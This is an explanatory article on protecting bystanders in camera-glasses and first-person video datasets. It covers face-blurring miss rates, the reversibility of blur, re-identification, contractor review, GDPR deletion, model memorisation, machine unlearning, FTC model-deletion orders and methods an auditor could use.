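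EgoBlur found only 43 percent of faces that were partly in the picture in colour footage. A stranger at the next table is more likely than a friend to be at the edge of a wide-angle picture, so EgoBlur is more likely to miss the people who know least about the camera. Partial faces are also harder to recognise, which limits the harm. *EgoEMS* (2025), which describes first-person video of emergency medical work, adds a second detector and tracks faces forwards and backwards in time, because EgoBlur may miss faces that are side-on or partly hidden.

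A face detector that works well with one camera may fail with another. *The Visual Experience Dataset* reports that RetinaFace, a publicly available detector, found over 99 percent of faces in a sample of typical frames and over 87 percent in the most challenging recordings. Hughes, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCap-10k*, ran RetinaFace on video from a hat with six cameras, where it found only about a quarter of the faces. The hat's lenses distort the edges of the picture and often show faces from above. The team had to train its own detector, which found 77 percent.

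Meta has since released a newer version of its software. According to Meta's *EgoBlur* page, developers fine-tuned the new face model on 250,000 images. Anyone can download the model and test it on their own footage, but outsiders can't repeat Meta's benchmark because it uses an internal dataset. The published figures also come from research recordings, so they don't show how well Meta filters footage from the glasses it sells.

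### How many clear frames get through?

Suppose a detector misses a face in 2 percent of frames, and the stranger is in view for ten seconds at 30 frames a second. The expected number of frames that show the face clearly is

$$300 \times 0.02 = 6$$

If each frame had an independent 2 percent chance of leaving the face visible, the chance of hiding it in all 300 frames would be $0.98^{300}$, or about 0.2 percent. Nearly every clip would therefore show the face at least once, and one clear frame may be enough to recognise someone.

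Missed detections cluster because a face that is hard to detect in one frame is usually still hard to detect a thirtieth of a second later, when the person is still looking away or the light is still bad. Umair and colleagues found that their software, which masks whole bodies, covered over 98 percent of the pixels showing people in most types of clip, but only 88 percent in clips where the wearer moved their head quickly.

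In an extreme case, the detector might miss one person throughout a ten-second clip and never miss the other 49 people, who each appear in a separate, similar clip. The average would still be six clear frames per clip, and a company could truthfully report 98 percent accuracy in either case.

Clustering also makes tracking less effective. Suppose the software covers a missed face whenever the detector found it in the frame just before or after. If misses were independent, a face would stay visible in a frame only when the detector missed it in that frame and both adjacent ones, which gives about $300 \times 0.02^3 = 0.0024$ clear frames per clip. But if the detector never finds a face, the software can't track it, and the face stays visible throughout.

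The table applies the same calculation to published results. The tests used slightly different scoring rules, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Tracking would lower the numbers in the last column.

| Detector and footage | Faces found | Expected clear frames out of 300, before tracking |
|---|---|---|
| EgoBlur, colour video from Meta's research glasses | 93.8% | 19 |
| EgoBlur, same video, faces only partly in the picture | 43.0% | 171 |
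| RoboCap's own detector, video from the camera hat | 77.3% | 68 |
| RetinaFace, video from the camera hat | 25.1% | 225 |

Hughes and colleagues chose a less sensitive setting for their face detector to get better training data, which left some bystanders unprotected. A more sensitive setting found 88 percent of faces but produced four times as many false alarms. False alarms often blur the wearer's hands or the object they are holding, which must be visible in footage used to train robots.

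### Can someone reverse the blur?

A Gaussian blur spreads out the information in an image but does not destroy all of it. *Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Meta, showed that a program can reverse a blur by searching for an image that would produce the same blurred result. The researchers tested this on digits and licence plates to avoid exposing real people. Licence-plate recognition software read 35 percent of the characters after a light blur and 88 percent after the researchers reversed it. With a stronger blur, reversal raised the share from 26 to 60 percent.

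These results are a worst case, because the attacker knew exactly which blurring program and settings the researchers had used. A face also has far more possible variations than a digit. But there is little reason to risk blurring, because the same attack failed when the researchers replaced the characters with a few coarse blocks of colour.

Hughes and colleagues describe their Gaussian blur as irreversible because they publish only the blurred video and withhold the originals. This keeps the original files from the public, but it doesn't rule out a partial reconstruction from the blurred pixels. Filling each blurred area with a single colour instead would be safer.

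### What still identifies a person

Even perfect face blurring does not disguise a person's voice. The simplest remedy is to record no sound, as the RoboCap team did. Glasses with a voice assistant need a microphone, but the software could discard all audio except the wearer's question.

People are also recognisable by how they move. Umair and colleagues reduced videos of 50 walking people to the positions of 17 points on the body. A recognition program trained on such data identified the right person 90 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for guessing. The rate fell to 26 percent after the team's software altered the movements. Guests sitting in a café reveal less through movement than people walking, and an attacker needs earlier recordings of the same people. The threat is therefore more serious for continuous capture than for one picture of a menu.

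Replacing a person's appearance may not help if their outline stays the same. Umair and colleagues also tested DeepPrivacy2, which paints a synthetic person over the real one. A program that recognises silhouettes was right 37 percent of the time on the altered video, compared with 11 percent for guessing. This was almost the same as its result on the original video.

The location shown in a video can also reveal who people are. *EgoPrivacy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied what first-person video reveals about the camera wearer, who rarely appears in it. Models trained for the task matched a clip to another by the same wearer 81 percent of the time, and to another from the same place 89 percent of the time. Models without that training succeeded at most 5 and 29 percent of the time, respectively, so this matching currently takes some effort and suitable data.

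The study didn't test bystanders, but the consequence for them is fairly clear. If someone works out whose kitchen a clip shows, the person with the blurred face making coffee probably lives there. Meta doesn't need to work out whose kitchen it is, because it knows which account sent the clip. Anyone who knows the wearer could identify a blurred companion who appears at breakfast every weekend.

More thorough methods replace the whole body with a generated one. *Generative Video Anonymization* (2026) tests this on camera-glasses footage from the Belvedere Museum in Vienna, where the software must change the visitors but leave the people in the paintings alone. These methods need a lot of computing power. Umair and colleagues note that one of them takes minutes to process a five-second clip on a data-centre chip, so for now they suit published datasets better than live use.

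### What blurring costs a model

Blurring footage usually makes the models trained on it only slightly worse. Mahloujifar and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, and found that blurring the faces lowered its accuracy from 75.9 to 75.0 percent. Filling each face with a single colour lowered accuracy by half a point. Blurring lowered the scores of models that estimate the position of people's bodies by one to two points.

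*DataComp* (2023), a project on training data for models that link images and text, also found that blurring made little difference, but warns that it may do more harm to models that generate faces. It would presumably also do more harm to a model that reads facial expressions or works out who is speaking.

To rely on legitimate interest under the GDPR, the company would have to show that it needs the stranger's face. A percentage point of accuracy is weak evidence of that need for a model that identifies dishes.

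### Who gets to look

Blurring protects people from reviewers only if it happens before the review. Developing the blurring tool may also require people to look at faces. Hughes and colleagues trained their detector on about 1,000 hours of video in which people had drawn boxes around faces.

Meta says it filters material before contractors see it, but workers in Nairobi described intimate scenes that got through. Jacobs, in *Meta's smart glasses raise privacy alarms as data labelers review intimate recordings*, links this footage to "live AI", a mode in which the camera and microphones stay on for a whole session. That would explain how reviewers came to see scenes that no wearer would ask an assistant about. A simple control would be to keep only the seconds around a question and delete the rest of the session before anyone can review it.

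Companies can also show reviewers less of each picture. An annotator labelling soup needs to see only the bowl, so the software could crop out everything else. This wouldn't work for tasks that depend on the whole scene, such as describing a room to a blind wearer, but many labelling tasks are narrow.

In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, accused Ring, Amazon's home camera company, of failing to limit access to customers' videos. The FTC alleged that every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine had access to all the videos, whether or not their work required it. One employee allegedly watched thousands of recordings of women in bedrooms and bathrooms before a colleague noticed.

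*HABIT* (Song, Jeong et al., 2026) describes much tighter rules for a dataset of people working alongside robots. Staff can open only the files they need and must log in with two-factor authentication. The system records each access, and the team reviews everyone's permissions every three months. Participants' names and consent forms are stored separately, and only the lead researcher can open them. These rules are easier to apply to a dataset showing about ten employees than to millions of clips, but large companies already run similar systems for other sensitive data.

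If a company sends footage from Hamburg to Nairobi for review, the reviewer is less likely to recognise a bystander than one in Hamburg would be, but the bystander will find it harder to enforce any rights in Kenya. Under the GDPR, a company that uses a contractor as its processor remains responsible for the data, and it needs additional safeguards to send data to countries whose data protection the EU hasn't recognised as adequate.

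Reviewers could be a useful control because they are the first to know when a filter fails. A company could let them reject a clip with one click, then delete the clip and count the rejections. According to Jacobs, workers said that complaints about the footage had no effect.

### What happens when a bystander objects

Suppose the stranger in the café later learns that the person at the next table was wearing camera glasses, and wants Meta to delete any picture of them. Bystanders rarely find out about the glasses, and even this one still doesn't know whether a picture was taken or whether Meta has it.

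The stranger would then have to find the picture among everything Meta holds. A date, a time and the name of the café might narrow the search if Meta kept location data. Asking the wearer may be the most practical step, because the app groups questions by account and the wearer could search them much more easily. Otherwise Meta might have to search its archive for the stranger's face, which would mean creating face templates.

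If Meta has blurred a stranger's face, it may be unable to find the picture when the stranger makes a request about it, and the GDPR doesn't require a company to collect extra data just to identify the person asking. That is acceptable if the blurring works, but much less so if people can still recognise the stranger in a picture that the search software can't find.

Testing the trained model wouldn't settle whether the stranger's picture was used to train it. "Membership inference" tests look for signs that a particular example was in a model's training data. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that such tests did barely better than guessing in most of the cases tried. Those models handled text, not pictures, but the stranger would also need a copy of the picture to run the test, and they have never seen it.

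### One picture, many copies

If Meta finds the picture, it still has to find the copies, which may be on the wearer's phone, on Meta's servers, at the contractor, in a training set and in backups.

The Hamburg data protection authority found that even wearers have trouble deleting their own data. PPC Land reports that when the authority tested the app in autumn 2025, wearers couldn't delete all their chats with the assistant at once. Meta added that option in spring 2026, but wearers still have to clear the voice activity log separately. Withdrawing consent to the storage of voice recordings stops new ones but doesn't delete the old ones. The app's "Data & Privacy" section lets wearers export their data but not change this consent setting, which is several menus deep under the device settings.

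These findings concern the app and don't show what Meta deletes on its servers, but they are still a bad sign for bystanders. If the friend asks the wearer to delete everything from lunch, the wearer may clear the chat in good faith and leave the friend's remarks in another log. The friend could object to Meta, but third parties' objections don't apply to material Meta has already used.

Recordings are even harder to delete once a dataset has been published. Song and colleagues promise to remove a participant's recordings from their own copies within fourteen business days of a request, and to leave them out of later releases. Their consent form also warns that they can't recall copies other people have already downloaded.

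### Do models reproduce their training pictures?

Deleting every copy of a video showing a bystander would not change the parameters of a model already trained on it. How much this matters depends on whether the model can reveal anything about the bystander.

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) tested whether image generators reproduce pictures from their training data. They took the 350,000 most frequently repeated pictures in the training data of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and used the model to generate 500 images from each picture's caption. The model produced near-copies of about a hundred of the pictures, more than half of which showed a recognisable person. That is about 0.03% of the pictures tested, even though the researchers had chosen those most likely to reappear.

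A single picture from the café is therefore unlikely to be reproduced by a model. Video and continuous capture are riskier because they produce many nearly identical pictures. An hour in the café could add hundreds of pictures of the same guest to a training set. Removing near-duplicates before training would be an easy way to reduce the risk.

Models that don't generate pictures can also retain details of individual training pictures. In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) gave some image models only the background of a training picture, such as water or grass, and could often infer which object had been in the foreground, though this is still far short of naming a stranger.

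### Removing a picture from a model

The reliable way to remove a picture's influence from a model is to delete the picture and retrain the model from scratch. Doing this for every objection is far too expensive with a large model.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) proposed a cheaper method in *Machine Unlearning*. The developer divides the training data into separate groups, trains a small model on each, and combines their answers. To remove a picture, the developer retrains only the model for that picture's group. With 20 groups of equal size, one objection requires about a twentieth of the work. But 20 objections spread at random would affect, on average,

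$$20 \times \left(1 - 0.95^{20}\right) \approx 13$$

of the groups, so the saving shrinks quickly as more people object. Each model also learns from less data, which can make the combined answers worse. And the developer has to plan for this before training, so it can't repair an existing model.

Other methods adjust the finished model directly. The simplest one reverses the usual training step. Training lowers the error $L$ on a picture $x$ with the question $q$ and the correct answer $y$, and this form of unlearning raises it:

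$$\theta' = \theta + \eta \, \nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x, q),\, y\big)$$

This is fast, but it can damage what the model learned from other pictures, such as what soup looks like. It may also hide the information without removing it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested several unlearning methods on language models. Models treated with methods designed to preserve their general abilities retained an average of 21 percent of the knowledge the methods were meant to remove. When the researchers compressed the models by storing each parameter less precisely, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83 percent.

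Unlearning a picture in this way also requires the developer to have the picture. A company that promptly deletes the stranger's picture can no longer use it to correct the model, but keeping it for this purpose would not fully honour the request.

For one café picture, the sensible remedy is probably to delete all copies and leave it out of the next training run. Companies replace their models often, so the picture's influence would disappear when they retire the old model, unless they build the new one on the old parameters or train it on the old model's answers. Retraining immediately would make sense if a model had reproduced someone's face, or if a company had used a large amount of footage unlawfully.

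### US orders to delete models

US regulators have made companies delete entire models. The best-known case is Everalbum, which offered a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had used customers' photos to develop face recognition and had kept photos from closed accounts despite promising to delete them. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photos from closed accounts, the face templates it had made without express consent, and any face recognition models it had developed with users' photos or videos.

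Later settlements extended the remedy to other kinds of data:

- In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms that it had derived from children's data collected without their parents' permission.
- In 2023, Ring agreed to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed, and to accept restrictions on human review.
- Later that year, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete the images it had used to recognise suspected shoplifters, along with any algorithms it had developed from them.

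Ring's settlement is closest to the Nairobi case because it covers both human review and training. Rite Aid's is the most useful precedent for bystanders because the people in its database were shoppers who had never signed up for anything.

None of this gives the stranger a right to have a model deleted. The FTC decides which cases to bring, and these companies settled, so no court had to decide the limits of the remedy. The orders are easiest to justify when most of the training data was unlawful and the model had a narrow purpose. A general model may have been trained on billions of lawful examples and a few million pictures from glasses, and destroying it would punish the company far more than it would help anyone in the pictures. The threat of deletion may still be useful, because a company that could lose a model has a reason to record where its training data came from.

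### People who agree to wear a camera

Companies can avoid some of these problems by recruiting people to record for them. *Ego4D* (2021), a collection of over 3,000 hours of everyday first-person video by an international group of universities and Meta, became an early model for this. Wearers gave informed consent, could withdraw, and could review and cut their own recordings. As a general rule, the team had to either get consent from everyone in a controlled setting or blur faces and other identifying details in footage from public places. Some universities used commercial software to do the blurring. Each institution wrote its own policy, so some were stricter than others.

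By 2025–26, demand had shifted towards video for training robots. A robot can learn to fold clothes or solder a circuit board partly from footage of human hands doing the same, and such footage is much cheaper than having people operate robots by remote control. The new collections are far larger than Ego4D. RoboCap-10k contains 10,000 hours, and Hughes and colleagues list a competitor that plans to release 100,000 hours licensed for commercial training.

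Employees in 11 countries wear the RoboCap hat during their normal paid shifts. Participation was voluntary, and each wearer signed a consent form and received extra pay. Their employers also signed an agreement. Hughes and colleagues state that nobody uses the footage to evaluate individual workers. These conditions are good by the standards of smart glasses, although an employee may find it awkward to refuse a project that their employer has already approved.

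The consent procedure covers only the people who wear the hat, so co-workers and customers have to rely on face blurring and the lack of sound. These measures may be enough for someone who walks past in the background, but they give weaker protection to a colleague who works at the next machine all day, whose build, clothes and movements appear in many hours of published video. About 370 hours of the dataset show retail work and another 210 show personal care and animal services, where the customer may be the main subject in view.

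At least the colleagues would be easy to ask for consent, because they are in the same building every day and the project already has a local organiser. Customers are harder, but a shop could put up a sign and have the employee take the hat off on request.

The problem is most serious in homes, where a partner, child or flatmate may spend hours in front of the camera while the wearer gets the money. Blurring their faces does little to protect their privacy if the viewer can identify the home. Hughes and colleagues compare twelve datasets, several of which were filmed at least partly in homes. Their table lists the type of camera, the setting and whether the data include 3D hand positions, but it has no column for bystander consent. The omission is natural in a robotics paper, but it also shows which features buyers of such data are used to comparing.

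EPIC-KITCHENS, a 2018 collection of cooking videos, asked participants to record only when they were alone in the kitchen. A company that pays for household footage today could set the same condition and reject clips in which a second person appears. It would lose footage of people cooking together, which might be needed to train a household robot. To collect that footage, it could ask everyone in the home to sign a consent form.

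### How an auditor could check

Outsiders can't see most of these controls, and a company's own description of them is weak evidence. An auditor with access to the system could test many of them by planting test images. For example, volunteers could sit near someone who is using the glasses to ask about a menu, and the auditor could trace the volunteers' images through the company's systems. Because the auditor knows which images went in, they could easily spot a face that wasn't blurred or a copy that wasn't deleted.

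| Control | Stage | How an auditor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding sound and unneeded video | Before upload | Compare what the glasses captured with what reached the server |
| Face blurring | Before review or training | Count clear frames for each volunteer, including at the edge of the picture and during fast head movement |
| Blurring that nobody can reverse | Before review or training | Try to reconstruct volunteers' faces, and search for stored originals |
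| Hiding bodies and places | Before publication | Train a recognition program on the altered footage and see whom it can identify |
| Filtering intimate scenes | Before human review | Submit staged clips with actors and count how many reach a reviewer |
| Access limits | Human review | Compare access logs with assigned tasks, and try to open or download other files |
| Deletion by contractors | After labelling | Search the contractor's systems for planted clips after the deletion date |
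| Deletion on request | Storage | Ask the company to delete a planted clip, then look for it in logs, backups and training sets |
| Exclusion from later training | Before the next training run | Compare digital fingerprints of deleted clips, and of near-duplicates, with the list of training files |
| Retraining or unlearning | Finished model | Compare the model's answers about planted pictures with those of a model that never saw them, before and after compression |
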